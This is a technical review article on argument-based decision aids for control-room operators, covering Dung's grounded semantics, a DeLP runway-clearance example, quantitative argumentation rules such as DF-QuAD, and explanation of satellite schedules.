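# Argument-based decision support for operators in safety-critical control rooms

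## Control room operators, decision aids and arguments

Argument-based decision support is software that advises a human operator by building arguments for and against an action and working out which ones hold up against the others. It grew out of computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that models how people reach conclusions from incomplete or contradictory information. Control rooms are an obvious application because operators there run chemical plants, power grids, nuclear reactors, air traffic, warships and satellites from a distance, mostly through screens, and a wrong decision can kill people or wreck equipment. However, nearly all the argument-based systems for control rooms are research prototypes, and most of the experiments with real operators tested other kinds of decision aid.

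### What an operator does

In a modern chemical plant, machines do most of the controlling. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes how small industrial computers connected to the valves and motors usually make the routine adjustments, while the operator watches a screen that gathers the signals from the instruments. When a measurement crosses a preset threshold, an alarm appears, and the operator has to work out what has gone wrong, predict what each possible remedy would do, and pick one. Staff of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describe a similar shift in nuclear plants, from physical actions that anyone can observe towards supervisory control, which is largely mental.

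Power grid operators have a wider choice of remedies but less advance indication of which will work. They can reroute power by changing how lines connect, alter production, cut consumption by a few percent or draw on batteries. Switching a line is quick, but starting up a power station can take hours, so operators have to make some decisions before a problem occurs. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), all at the French grid company RTE, reported in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that operators had dozens of screens but little software that suggested what to do, and that they mostly explored solutions by hand, checked them in a simulator and relied on experience.

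Much of a satellite operator's work is sorting collision warnings. A satellite in low orbit may receive hundreds of warnings a week, of which about two remain after automatic filtering and need a person's assessment, according to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026). The European Space Agency typically orders a manoeuvre once the estimated chance of collision passes 1 in 10,000. If the estimates are right, almost none of the manoeuvres ordered near that threshold prevent a collision. Operators accept this because a collision, though rare, costs far more than the fuel.

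Most control rooms have some mixture of too many alarms, too little time, data that may be wrong and errors with serious consequences. The training simulator that Mietkiewicz and colleagues used, a model of a formaldehyde plant, has 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant because real alarms often are. Under such load, people fall back on mental shortcuts. Operators also remain responsible for their decisions, whatever software they use. Marot and colleagues treat this as a fixed requirement for critical systems, which is one reason they argue for an assistant and against a fully autonomous grid.

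### Displays, alarms, recommendations and automatic action

One tank in the formaldehyde simulator illustrates the differences between four things software can do for an operator. Nitrogen flowing into the tank keeps its pressure between about 101,200 and 102,600 pascals. A display shows the current pressure. An alarm draws attention to a pressure outside its limits but doesn't offer a remedy. A recommendation, which air traffic studies call an advisory, names an action, such as switching the nitrogen valve to manual and setting the flow to 5.6 cubic metres per hour, and leaves the operator to carry it out. With automatic action, the software changes the flow itself.

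In the simulator's first scenario, the automatic control has failed. The nitrogen stops, the pump keeps running and the pressure drops. Any remedy then depends on the operator, who needs a way to decide whether to follow the decision aid's advice.

### Arguments, attacks and defeaters

In this field, an argument is a set of premises and rules that together support a claim. García and Simari's *Defeasible Logic Programming* adds two conditions: the rules must not contradict each other or the known facts, and the set must contain nothing unnecessary. It also separates strict rules, which have no exceptions (all penguins are birds), from defeasible ones, which hold unless something counts against them (birds usually fly). Most operating knowledge is defeasible. For example, "if the tank pressure is falling, raise the nitrogen flow" is normally good advice, but it may not be if the pressure gauge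 is broken.

One argument attacks another when it gives a reason against the other's claim, one of its premises or its use of a rule in the case at hand. In García and Simari's definition, an attacking argument defeats its target only if it is not weaker than the target, which includes cases where neither outranks the other. Strength might come from an explicit ranking of rules or from a preference for the argument that uses more specific information. Defeaters can themselves have defeaters, forming chains of arguments. A claim is warranted if its argument is still undefeated after every chain has been considered.

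Arguments can also support, or strengthen, one another. Researchers have combined support with attack in bipolar frameworks. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) gives a small example in which one argument attacks an optimistic claim while two others support it, one with historical references and one with data. Some bipolar frameworks also attach numbers to the arguments.

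### Dung's framework, worked through

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the standard way of computing which arguments survive. Dung started from the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and made it precise. An argumentation framework consists only of a set of arguments and a list of which attacks which, so the theory ignores what the arguments contain.

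Take three invented arguments about the nitrogen tank:

- A: The gauge shows falling pressure, so raise the nitrogen flow.
- B: The gauge is overdue for calibration, so its reading is no basis for action.
- C: A technician calibrated the gauge this morning, so it is not overdue.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Dung calls an argument acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks it, something in S attacks that attacker. In other words, S can defend it. Write F(S) for all the arguments that S can defend. The grounded extension, or grounded result, is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, and in a finite framework one finds it by starting from nothing and applying F repeatedly:

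1. F(∅) = {C}. Nothing attacks C, so it needs no defence. A and B both have attackers, and the empty set cannot answer them.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}. C attacks B, which was the only objection to A, so A comes in. B stays out because nothing attacks C.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing changes, so the computation stops.

The grounded result is {A, C}, and the recommendation is to raise the flow. If the technician had forgotten to log the work, C would be missing. The first step would then give {B}, the second would give {B} again, and A would be excluded. Losing that one maintenance record would reverse the advice. So would keeping C and adding a fourth argument, D, that the technician had calibrated a different gauge.

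The grounded result is cautious. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else bears on them, neither is accepted and the result is empty. Dung's other main notion, the preferred extension, would instead give two alternatives, one for each side. An empty result accurately reflects the unresolved conflict, but it's not much help to an operator whose tank is losing pressure, so practical systems usually use argument strength to break ties. Every method evaluates only the arguments in the framework. If nobody encoded the fact that the nitrogen line is shut for repair, A is still accepted.

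### An aid that calculates instead

The aid that Mietkiewicz and colleagues built for the same tank gets to its advice by a different route. Its core is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of variables such as pressure, flow and pump power. The network holds probabilities for how each variable depends on the others, a list of the operator's possible decisions, and a cost for each bad outcome. It covers ten one-minute steps, so it forecasts ten minutes ahead. For each action *a* it computes an expected utility,

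EU(*a*) = Σⱼ U(*a*, *h*ⱼ) · P(*h*ⱼ | ε),

where the *h*ⱼ are the possible states of affairs, ε is the observed data and U is the value of each outcome. It then recommends the action with the highest total. The builders put the cost of a tank explosion at roughly a million dollars. If one setting left a 2% chance of explosion and another 0.1% (made-up figures), the expected losses would be $20,000 and $1,000, and the second setting would win.

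The software uses the same network to find faults. It compares the probability of seeing all the readings together with the product of their separate probabilities. If the product is larger, the readings conflict, and the software looks for a fault that would explain the conflict. In the first scenario, the controller is set to automatic but the nitrogen flow is far below what automatic control should deliver, which a failed control valve would explain. The diagram then recommends manual control with a flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour, and a second component, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), picks 5.6 from that range. If the second component's figure falls outside the range, the software uses the diagram's recommendation instead. The builders tested the aid on 48 volunteers, mostly students, with mixed results.

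This aid outputs an action and also shows the operator the detected fault and its possible consequences. Its diagram follows the plant's physical equations, which an engineer can inspect. It differs from an argument-based aid in how an operator can disagree with it. An operator who knows that the flow meter is stuck has to guess which probabilities to change, unless the builders gave a stuck meter its own variable. In an argument-based aid, the same fact becomes a new argument, and anyone can see what it attacks and trace which conclusions fail as a result.

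Dung's framework is at a disadvantage, however, when the situation is uncertain. Mietkiewicz and colleagues criticise two earlier aids for nuclear plants because rule-based methods are hard to apply under uncertainty, and the same objection applies to Dung's framework, which cannot represent a 2% chance. This is a serious gap for problems like satellite collisions, where the main question is how small a probability is small enough.

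### Justification and explanation

Being able to trace the reasons for a recommendation is useful only if the operator sees the right ones. The justification of a recommendation is the set of arguments from which the system computed it, and the explanation is what the operator sees or hears about it. Research communities often use the two words interchangeably, and *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020), which reviewed 217 studies, treated them as synonyms in its search. The difference matters in a control room because the explanation can differ from the justification.

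An explanation is faithful if it reports the reasons that determined the recommendation. Suppose the aid computed "raise the flow" from A and C above, but the screen shows only "Pressure falling: raise nitrogen flow". This message is true but omits the calibration, so an operator who knows that the technician worked on the wrong gauge would not know to object. A message that cited low pump speed, which played no part in the computation, would be worse. The operator could check the pump, find that its speed was indeed low, and still learn nothing about whether the advice was sound. The chemical plant aid's explanation is only partial, because the fault and its consequences account for going to manual control but not for choosing 5.6 over 5.

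Argument-based systems have an advantage here because they already justify their decisions with reasons. *rAIson* (Moraitis, Spanoudakis and Kakas, 2026) presents a commercial platform whose explanations trace the arguments and data that its reasoning engine, Gorgias, used to reach a decision. In the paper's example, a salary negotiation, the software normally refuses an offer that is only close to the expected salary, but accepts it if planned raises would take the pay well above that level within two years. A trace of an acceptance would contain both rules and the preference for the second over the first.

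An explanation can accurately reflect a system's reasoning and still be hard to understand. Early expert systems printed the chain of rules they had applied, and Nunes and Jannach note that non-experts often found these explanations so hard to follow that they were used mainly for debugging. They also excluded 57 papers from their review that mentioned explanations without detailing them, and they give work on argumentation as a main example. Much of the argumentation literature has claimed that arguments make good explanations without presenting any to users.

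### Override, overreliance and underreliance

Overriding a recommendation means rejecting it, changing it or stopping partway through acting on it. Whether an override or compliance is a mistake depends on whether the advice was right. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. An operator who accepts every recommendation on a day when the aid is always correct has not over-relied on it, though the same habit may lead to overreliance when the aid is wrong.

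Marot and colleagues count over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms. They warn that persuasive recommendations could lead staff to rely on the system and gradually lose the knowledge of the grid they would need if the system failed. They also warn that experts can become overconfident and overlook unusual information, which seems like it could lead to under-reliance, although they don't describe it that way.

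### Where argument-based aids have been tried

A search of research papers up to late 2026 turned up no argument-based aid in daily use in a control room, though one may exist without publicity, particularly in a navy. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) analyses 25 recent studies in depth. The closest to an argument-based aid among them is a nuclear plant aid that uses answer set programming, which computes conclusions from logical rules. The rAIson platform was open for beta testing in May 2026, and the applications its makers list include medical diagnosis, legislation on data access and the investigation of cyber-attacks, but not control rooms. The clearest case of routine use is a web form that police in the Netherlands have used since September 2019, according to the Dutch government Algorithm Register's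 *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*. It uses "argument logic" to check whether a citizen's fraud report contains enough information, ask for what is missing and advise on the next step, which the citizen can ignore. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) lists it among four argument-based applications designed for the Dutch police. People can take their time filling in the form. For decisions under time pressure there are only prototypes, including one that reasons about runway clearances and one built for naval operations rooms.

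## From rules and sensor readings to a recommendation

The runway prototype is small enough to work through by hand. *Assuring Safety in an Air Traffic Control System with Defeasible Logic Programming* (Gómez, Goron and Groza, 2014) sets out eleven rules for deciding whether a flight may land and traces what the software would recommend to a controller as the wind and the aircraft's fuel change. The work came out of ARGSAFE, an Argentine and Romanian project that also applied the method to software in medical devices. The worked example shows how such a system computes its advice, but the readings are illustrative and no controller took part.

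### Rules with exceptions

The rules are in defeasible logic programming, or DeLP, the language that García and Simari designed. Besides strict and defeasible rules, a DeLP program contains facts, which here are the sensor readings, plus the statements that r01 is a runway and f701 is a flight. Only one of the eleven rules is strict: a flight with a critical failure has clearance to land. The other ten are defeasible:

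- A flight usually has clearance if landing is not forbidden, and usually lacks it if landing is forbidden (two rules).
- Landing is usually forbidden on a windy runway and usually not forbidden on a calm one (two rules).
- Landing is usually not forbidden for a flight with fuel trouble.
- Landing is usually not forbidden for a flight with fuel trouble when the runway is windy.
- A runway is windy if the wind is above 15 knots and calm if it is below 15 (two rules).
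- A flight has fuel trouble if it has less than 15 minutes of fuel left, and doesn't if it has more (two rules).

The rule about fuel trouble on a windy runway settles the hardest case in the example, even though the rule before it already covers every flight with fuel trouble.

The software needs an argument that landing is not forbidden before it concludes that a flight may land. Finding no reason to forbid the landing is not enough.

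Writing rules this way suits operating procedures, which tend to consist of a general instruction and a growing list of exceptions. In *Logical Control of an Elevator with Defeasible Logic*, Covington (1999) argued that an existing elevator control program becomes more concise in a related language, because the programmer can state general rules and then add exceptions, as people do when they explain something complicated. The programmer can also add an exception without changing the general rule. García and Simari compare this with default logic, an older formalism, where the programmer must rewrite a rule that molluscs usually have shells to exclude octopuses and their relatives. In DeLP, the programmer adds a second rule about those animals, and the software determines which rule prevails.

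### Building an argument

Suppose the controller asks whether f701 may land on r01 at time 10, when the wind is 3 knots. The software searches for a chain of rules that leads from the facts to the claim that the flight has clearance. It finds three defeasible rules that together form an argument: the wind is below 15 knots, so the runway is calm, so landing is not forbidden, so the flight has clearance.

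Another argument can attack the final claim or any step leading to it. It can't attack a fact or a claim that follows from facts by strict rules alone, as García and Simari prove. This is reasonable for definitions but less so for instrument readings. In the nitrogen tank example, one counterargument was that the gauge was overdue for calibration. The runway program treats every wind reading as a fact, so a similar counterargument could only attack the step from "16 knots" to "windy". The program has no rule that would produce such an attack, so an engineer would have to add one.

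### Deciding which argument is stronger

When two arguments conflict, Gómez and colleagues rank them by generalized specificity, under which an argument is stronger if it uses more information or reaches its conclusion more directly. García and Simari's standard example is a hen called Tina. All chickens are birds, and birds usually fly, but chickens usually don't. The argument that Tina doesn't fly because she is a chicken is stronger than the argument that she flies because she is a bird, since "bird" is the broader category. If Tina is also scared, and scared chickens usually do fly, this additional fact gives a stronger argument that she flies, which defeats the argument that she doesn't.

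The formal test asks which facts would be enough to set off each argument, given the strict rules. Argument P is strictly more specific than argument Q if:

1. every set of facts that sets off P also sets off Q, and
2. at least one set of facts sets off Q but not P.

The test ignores any set of facts from which the conclusion follows by strict rules alone. For Tina, the fact "chicken" sets off both arguments, because chickens are birds, but "bird" sets off only the argument for flying, so the argument against flying is more specific.

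DeLP distinguishes proper defeaters, which are more specific than their targets, from blocking defeaters, where neither argument is more specific. When a defeater attacks an intermediate step, the software compares it only with the part of the target that leads up to that step.

Comparing arguments by specificity doesn't require a written list of priorities. According to *Computing Generalized Specificity* (2003), the preference between rules emerges during the analysis and depends on the context. The drawback is that specificity depends only on how the rules fit together, not on which mistake would kill more people. García and Simari therefore made the comparison method replaceable. In their alternative, engineers rank the rules, and one argument is preferred to another if at least one of its rules outranks a rule in the other and no rule in the other outranks any of its own. For a control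 room, ranking seems better wherever two hazards compete, although it creates more work for the rule writers and more room to argue about the ranking.

### Four outputs, and the first thirty time units

The software tests both the claim that the flight has clearance and the claim that it doesn't. Gómez and colleagues map the result to one of four recommendations:

- *Perform*, if the claim is warranted.
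- *Do not perform*, if its negation is warranted.
- *Unable to reach recommendation*, if neither is warranted.
- *Not applicable*, if the question lies outside the language of the program and its data, as a question about an unlisted flight would.

"Do not perform" therefore requires a surviving argument against landing. The software gives the third output both when it has no relevant data and when it has strong arguments on both sides, and a controller would want to tell these situations apart. Another sensor reading would probably fix the lack of data but might not resolve the conflict.

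The results up to time 40 are as follows. Gómez and colleagues don't specify the length of a time unit.

| Time | Wind on r01 (knots) | Fuel left on f701 (minutes) | Recommendation on landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no reading | no reading | Unable to reach recommendation |
| 10 | 3 | no reading | Perform |
| 20 | 30 | no reading | Do not perform |
| 30 | 40 | 60 | Do not perform |
| 40 | 16 | 12 | Perform |

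At time 0 the software can't build an argument for or against landing. At time 10 it can build the three-step argument above, and no argument opposes it. At time 20 the wind is 30 knots, so the runway is windy, landing is forbidden and the flight lacks clearance. Again, there is no opposing argument.

The same argument determines the recommendation at time 30. Gómez and colleagues remark that the fuel reading plays a part there, although it appears not to. They are right that a low reading would have changed the result. But the actual reading of 60 minutes only supports the conclusion that the flight has no fuel trouble, which no other rule uses. The recommendation would have been the same without any fuel reading.

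### Time 40: landing on a windy runway

At time 40 the wind is 16 knots, just over the limit, and the aircraft has 12 minutes of fuel. Four arguments matter, which I will not name by the paper's letters but by what they do:

- Clear: 12 minutes of fuel is fuel trouble, so landing is not forbidden, so the flight has clearance.
- Refuse: 16 knots makes the runway windy, so landing is forbidden, so the flight lacks clearance.
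- Forbid: 16 knots makes the runway windy, so landing is forbidden.
- Exempt: the flight has fuel trouble and the runway is windy, so landing is not forbidden.

The software tests Clear by building a dialectical tree. The argument under test goes at the root, and each argument's defeaters go directly below it until no acceptable defeaters remain.

Clear has two defeaters. Refuse attacks its final claim, and Forbid attacks its intermediate step that landing is not forbidden. Both are blocking defeaters, because low fuel without wind would activate only Clear, and wind without low fuel would activate only Refuse and Forbid.

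Exempt attacks Forbid directly and attacks Refuse at its intermediate conclusion, "landing is forbidden". Exempt is more specific than Forbid because any facts that activate Exempt must include the wind, and so also activate Forbid, whereas wind alone activates only Forbid. Exempt is therefore a proper defeater at both points. Forbid attacks Exempt in return but doesn't defeat it, because Forbid is less specific.

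The software then marks the tree from the leaves up. An argument with nothing below it is undefeated. Any other argument is defeated if at least one argument directly below it is undefeated, and undefeated if all of them are defeated. The finished tree looks like this:

- Clear: undefeated
  - Refuse: defeated
    - Exempt: undefeated
  - Forbid: defeated
    - Exempt: undefeated

The root is undefeated, so the claim is warranted and the recommendation is to perform the landing. The runway still counts as windy, but the step from "windy" to "forbidden" fails. No argument in the tree disputes that the runway is windy, and Exempt depends on it.

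Without the seemingly redundant rule, Exempt would disappear, and Clear and Refuse would block each other. Neither claim would then be warranted, so the software would return "Unable to reach recommendation" for an aircraft with 12 minutes of fuel.

This is partly because DeLP restricts what can go into a tree. Within one branch, arguments on the same side must be consistent with each other, the software can't reuse an argument or part of one, and only a proper defeater can answer a blocking defeater. García and Simari explain the last restriction with the example of Hobbes, a pet baby tiger. Being a tiger suggests that Hobbes is dangerous, while being a baby and being a pet each suggest that he isn't. Without the restriction, the pet argument could answer the tiger argument and reinstate the baby argument, so the software would in effect be counting the reasons on each side.

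### The tree as a justification

The marked tree justifies the recommendation and can also explain it. In a later paper, García and Simari propose showing the user every tree for the claim and every tree for its negation, with each argument marked as defeated or undefeated. They also recommend this to programmers for debugging. Such an explanation is faithful to the reasoning, but it could be long. Gómez and colleagues do not describe a display for controllers.

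Once the software finds one undefeated defeater, the argument above it in the tree is defeated, so the software can save time by skipping the remaining defeaters. The shortened tree gives the same answer but may omit an objection the operator would have liked to see.

A tree also depends on the version of defeasible logic that produced it. For time 40, Dung's grounded result matches DeLP's. It accepts Exempt first, because nothing defeats it, and then Clear. The two methods can give different results elsewhere. In one of García and Simari's examples, the program places Richard Nixon in Chicago, where people usually own guns but pacifists usually don't. Nixon is a Quaker, which suggests that he is a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he isn't. DeLP concludes that Nixon has a gun, because the opposing argument relies on his disputed pacifism. Dung's grounded result is empty, because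 it has to start from an undefeated argument and each of the four arguments has a defeater.

*Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System* (2026) describes a current rule system that comes with about a dozen argumentation theories, and notes that the literature contains many defeasible logics that differ slightly from one another. Anyone who checks a control room aid therefore needs to know which theory it uses as well as which rules it contains.

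### From sensor streams to a stream of recommendations

So far the software has answered one question about one moment. Gómez and colleagues add continuous queries, which repeat a question at regular intervals as new data arrive. Each sensor supplies a data stream, an endless list of values for one quantity. In the example, the wind stream begins 3, 30, 40, 16 and the fuel stream begins ⊥, ⊥, 60, 12, where ⊥ marks a missing reading. A third stream reports critical failures. The software turns each reading into a fact with a time attached, runs the clearance query and adds the answer to an output stream. The table shows the first recommendations in that stream, which continues with "Perform" at times 50 and 60, when the aircraft has a critical failure.

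A missing reading adds no fact, and the effect depends on which reading is missing. With neither wind nor fuel data, the software cannot reach a recommendation, which is sensible. If the wind reading had dropped out at time 40, nothing would have opposed Clear, and the recommendation would still have been to land. If the fuel reading had dropped out instead, both Clear and Exempt would have disappeared, and the recommendation would have changed to "Do not perform".

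Time 20 is the worrying case in the published example. The wind is 30 knots, the fuel reading is missing, and the program recommends against landing as firmly as it does at time 30, when the aircraft has an hour of fuel. If the aircraft had 12 minutes of fuel left, the program's rules would support landing. In a strong wind, the program treats unknown fuel as sufficient, and nothing in the recommendation alerts the controller to this.

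DeLP can handle this better. García and Simari allow rules with a second kind of negation, which holds whenever the software can't establish a claim. Their example is a rule against crossing railway tracks unless one is sure that no train is coming. An engineer could write a similar rule that allows a refusal only after the software has established that the flight has no fuel trouble. Alternatively, a controller who has heard the fuel state over the radio could enter it, since García and Simari's DeLP servers accept temporary facts with a single query.

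The rules also don't cover the times between readings. The example query runs at every time unit, but readings arrive every ten. Each rule requires a reading from the exact time queried, and no rule carries an older reading forward. If the rules were applied literally, the software could not reach a recommendation at time 15, even though it had a wind reading from time 10. A working system would need a rule for how long each reading stays valid, and setting that limit is a safety decision because wind can change faster than fuel.

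Recomputing everything at each step also takes time. *Incremental computation of warranted arguments in dynamic defeasible argumentation* (Alfano, Greco and Parisi, 2018) describes working out which claims are warranted as computationally demanding, and proposes tracking which claims a newly added rule could affect. *Incremental computation for structured argumentation over dynamic DeLP knowledge bases* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2021) reports that updating the answers this way was significantly faster than starting again, even with several simultaneous changes. The time saved hardly matters with eleven rules and one aircraft, but it might at a busy airport. Gómez and colleagues report no running times and leave feasibility as a real-world application for future work.

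### What the method costs

Someone has to write every rule, and the eleven here cover one runway, one flight and three measurements. None involves a second aircraft, even though Gómez and colleagues describe preventing collisions as a primary purpose of air traffic control. A realistic program would need rules for other traffic, wind direction, aircraft type and much else, and each new rule could interact with the existing ones. But the engineer doesn't have to choose numerical weights for the evidence, which some alternative methods require. The rules are also short enough to audit, and an audit of this program finds faults.

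The program classes a runway as windy above 15 knots, calm below 15, and neither at exactly 15, so it treats a wind of 16 knots the same as one of 60. If the wind varied between 14 and 16 knots, the recommendation for a flight with plenty of fuel would alternate between "Perform" and "Do not perform". Each recommendation would follow correctly from its reading, but a controller can't keep granting and withdrawing clearance while an aircraft is on its final approach. Engineers often deal with this by adding a margin, so that a runway classed as windy stays in that class until the wind falls below, say, 12 knots. The published program has no such margin and keeps no record of its previous advice.

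More strangely, the fuel limit can reverse the recommendation even when the wind doesn't change. Suppose the wind holds steady at 16 knots. The software recommends against landing when the aircraft has 16 minutes of fuel, but recommends landing two minutes later, when it has 14. A controller who expected the wind to hold would have done better to bring the aircraft in earlier, with more fuel in reserve. The software uses only current conditions, whereas the chemical plant aid could forecast ten minutes ahead.

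A controller would probably notice problems like these quickly, but the 2014 paper reports no test with controllers. Gómez, Goron and colleagues (2016) extended the approach with a formal verification method in *Assuring safety in air traffic control systems with argumentation and model checking*. For comparison, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports a study in which controllers thought aloud while watching two software agents direct simulated traffic. They judged one agent too cautious about a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, because the speed difference was 12 knots, "which is basically nothing".

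## Weighing arguments by numerical strength

The runway program only marks arguments as defeated or undefeated. A weighted argument graph gives every argument a number, so a strong reason can count for more than a weak one. Researchers call these graphs quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks and first developed them for debates about alternative designs. The evidence about them consists mainly of proofs, computer experiments and worked examples.

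### How the graph works

The graph consists of a set of arguments, a list of attacks, a list of supports, and a starting score between 0 and 1 for each argument. A rule then computes each argument's final strength, also between 0 and 1.

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes the two steps that most rules follow. The software first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into a single number, which is positive if the support is greater. It then moves the argument's starting score up or down according to that number. An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its starting score.

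The software starts with those unopposed, unsupported arguments and works towards the claim. One pass is enough if the graph has no loops, meaning that no chain of arguments leads back to its own beginning. Otherwise, the software repeats the update until the strengths stop changing, which in some graphs never happens. The examples below have no loops.

### An overloaded power line

Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016), introduced one of the most widely used rules, DF-QuAD. Write τ(a) for the starting score of argument a and σ(a) for its final strength. The first step is

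g(a) = ∏ (1 − σ(b)) − ∏ (1 − σ(c)),

where the first product runs over the attackers b, the second runs over the supporters c, and a product with nothing in it equals 1. The second step is

σ(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) · g(a) if g(a) is zero or more,

σ(a) = τ(a) + τ(a) · g(a) if g(a) is negative.

Net support moves the score part of the way towards 1, and net attack moves it part of the way towards 0.

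Suppose a grid operator is watching a heavily loaded line. The arguments and all the numbers here are illustrative:

- Claim: relieve this line now. Starting score 0.5.
- Supporter: the line is carrying more than its rated load. Starting score 0.8.
- Attacker: the forecast shows demand falling soon, so the load will drop without intervention. Starting score 0.4.

The first step gives g = (1 − 0.4) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The second gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. If a new forecast raises the attacker's strength to 0.9, then g = 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

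Now suppose the operator adds an argument, with a starting score of 0.5, that the forecast missed the last two evening peaks. This argument attacks the forecast and cuts its strength from 0.9 to 0.45, so the claim's strength recovers to about 0.68. In Dung's framework, this unanswered attack would have excluded the forecast altogether instead of halving its strength.

### The same arguments under another rule

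The quadratic energy rule, also widely used, replaces the products with sums. It subtracts the total strength of the attackers from the total strength of the supporters to get E, then computes h = E² / (1 + E²). If E is positive, the final strength is τ + (1 − τ) · h. If E is negative, it is τ − τ · h.

With the original scores, E = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and h = 0.16 / 1.16, or about 0.14. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14, or about 0.57. If the aid recommends an action only when its strength reaches 0.6, it recommends relieving the line under DF-QuAD but not under quadratic energy, even though the line, the forecast and the starting scores are the same.

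Adjusting the threshold for the second rule can remove the previous disagreement, since in this small graph a threshold of 0.52 under quadratic energy is equivalent to 0.6 under DF-QuAD. But no adjustment removes the next one. Suppose relieving the line would certainly cut off a hospital, so the attacker has strength 1, and there are three supporters at 0.8 each. DF-QuAD gives 0.496, just below the starting score, while quadratic energy gives 0.83. Once one attacker has reached 1, no number of supporters can lift a claim above its starting score under DF-QuAD. Under quadratic energy, enough supporters can, even though the hospital would certainly be cut off.

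In DF-QuAD, once one supporter reaches strength 1, adding more supporters changes nothing, so an operator could enter a good new reason and see no effect. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) lists several formal properties that DF-QuAD and quadratic energy share, but only quadratic energy has strict monotonicity, which rules out this kind of saturation.

The rules disagree fairly often. In *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026) generated 30,000 random sets of preferences for a robot that feeds a patient either slowly or quickly. The robot picks whichever option ends up stronger, without using a threshold. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy picked the same option in 85% of cases when the starting scores were centred on 0.5, and in 81% when they were not. The preferences were simulated and the single graph had only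 six arguments and two options, so these percentages wouldn't carry over to a power grid.

Civit and colleagues suggest that DF-QuAD's strong reactions may suit safety-critical settings, where the most important arguments should be decisive, and that quadratic energy suits explainable decision support, which needs consistent reasoning. Control room aids fit both descriptions, and new rules keep appearing, so no single rule is likely to prove best. Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues consider the search for a universally best decision support method ill-posed, and recommend that domain experts help compare methods by their assumptions as well as their outputs.

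Every recommendation the aid makes therefore depends on the choice of rule, and its builders should have to defend that choice like any other premise. A grid engineer can assess a reason such as "We chose DF-QuAD because a certain objection must never be outvoted." For an absolute prohibition, it seems safer still to exclude the action by a strict rule than to weigh arguments about it.

### Explaining a satellite's schedule

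*Explaining AI Decisions in Autonomous Satellite Scheduling via Computational Argumentation* (Powell and Riccardi, 2024) applies numerical weighing to the schedule of an Earth observation satellite. A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning decides at each moment whether the satellite should photograph one of ten targets, process an image, send one to the ground or stay idle. A separate argument layer then examines the schedule and weighs the reasons for and against each action.

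The inputs to this layer include battery power, free memory, light, whether the target is in view, whether a ground station is in reach, and how many images the mission still needs. They also include the probability that the scheduler assigned to each action. Conditions that favour an action get positive weights, and conditions that count against it get negative ones. Rival actions also attack the action, with weights based on their own probabilities. The software adds up all the weights, and the total can exceed 1. If an essential condition fails, such as having a ground station in reach, its weight is −5, which is meant to cancel all the support.

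At time 208, the scheduler chose to send down an image of target 4. The table compares this choice with the runner-up, sending down an image of target 7. It rounds the figures and omits attacks too small to matter.

| Condition or attack | Target 4 (chosen) | Target 7 (runner-up) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery power | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mission goal | 1 | 1 |
| Scheduler's own probability | 0.97 | 0.03 |
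| Processed image in memory | 1 | 1 |
| Ground station in reach | 1 | 1 |
| Attacks from other downlinks | −0.03 | −0.97 |
| Attacks from image processing | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| Total | 4.01 | 2.12 |

Powell and Riccardi conclude that the decision was justifiable. However, the physical conditions are identical for both targets, so the whole difference comes from the scheduler's own probability. This probability counts twice, as support for one action and as an attack on the other. The operator learns that both actions were possible and that the scheduler rated one much higher, but not why.

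The same is true of their second case, a choice between two images to process. The third case is more informative. The scheduler chose to photograph target 7, and the runner-up, target 10, was out of view, which accounts for about half the difference in their totals. But the results table gives the missing view a weight of −1, while the paper's formula gives −5. Using −5 would have lowered the runner-up's total from 1.49 to −2.51.

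The mission operator would see these results as a map of the scheduled action, the strongest alternative of each other type, and the conditions bearing on them. Different arrows show support, attack and neutral relations, each with a number. Powell and Riccardi tested the method by checking 3 of the 9,000 scheduled actions, one of each type except idling, and they report no trial with operators. Each moment already takes more than 3,500 calculations, and they list scalability as future work.

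The layer also uses only the conditions at the moment of the action. If the real reason for sending an image down now is to free memory for a target an hour later, the map cannot show that reason.

In the terms used here, the map is an explanation, not the justification, because the scheduler made its choice without these arguments. Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, criticises such separate layers for this reason and cites Powell and Riccardi's work as an example. Khan, who works for Serana AI, proposes extracting explanations from the scheduling model itself. To explain a rejected request, the software forces it into the schedule. If no valid schedule can include the request, the software removes constraints one at a time until it has a minimal set that blocks it. If a valid schedule can include it, the software lists the requests that would have to be dropped and the value the mission would lose.

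In 29% of cases on one test schedule, a post-hoc baseline cited factors that had not caused the decision. Every constraint cited by Khan's method passed its check. The test was small, was run by the method's developer, and did not measure the error rate of Powell and Riccardi's system. Khan's method also needs an explicit optimisation model, which a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning may not have. The two approaches can be combined, since Khan would allow an argument map to present the extracted reasons as long as the map adds no new claims.

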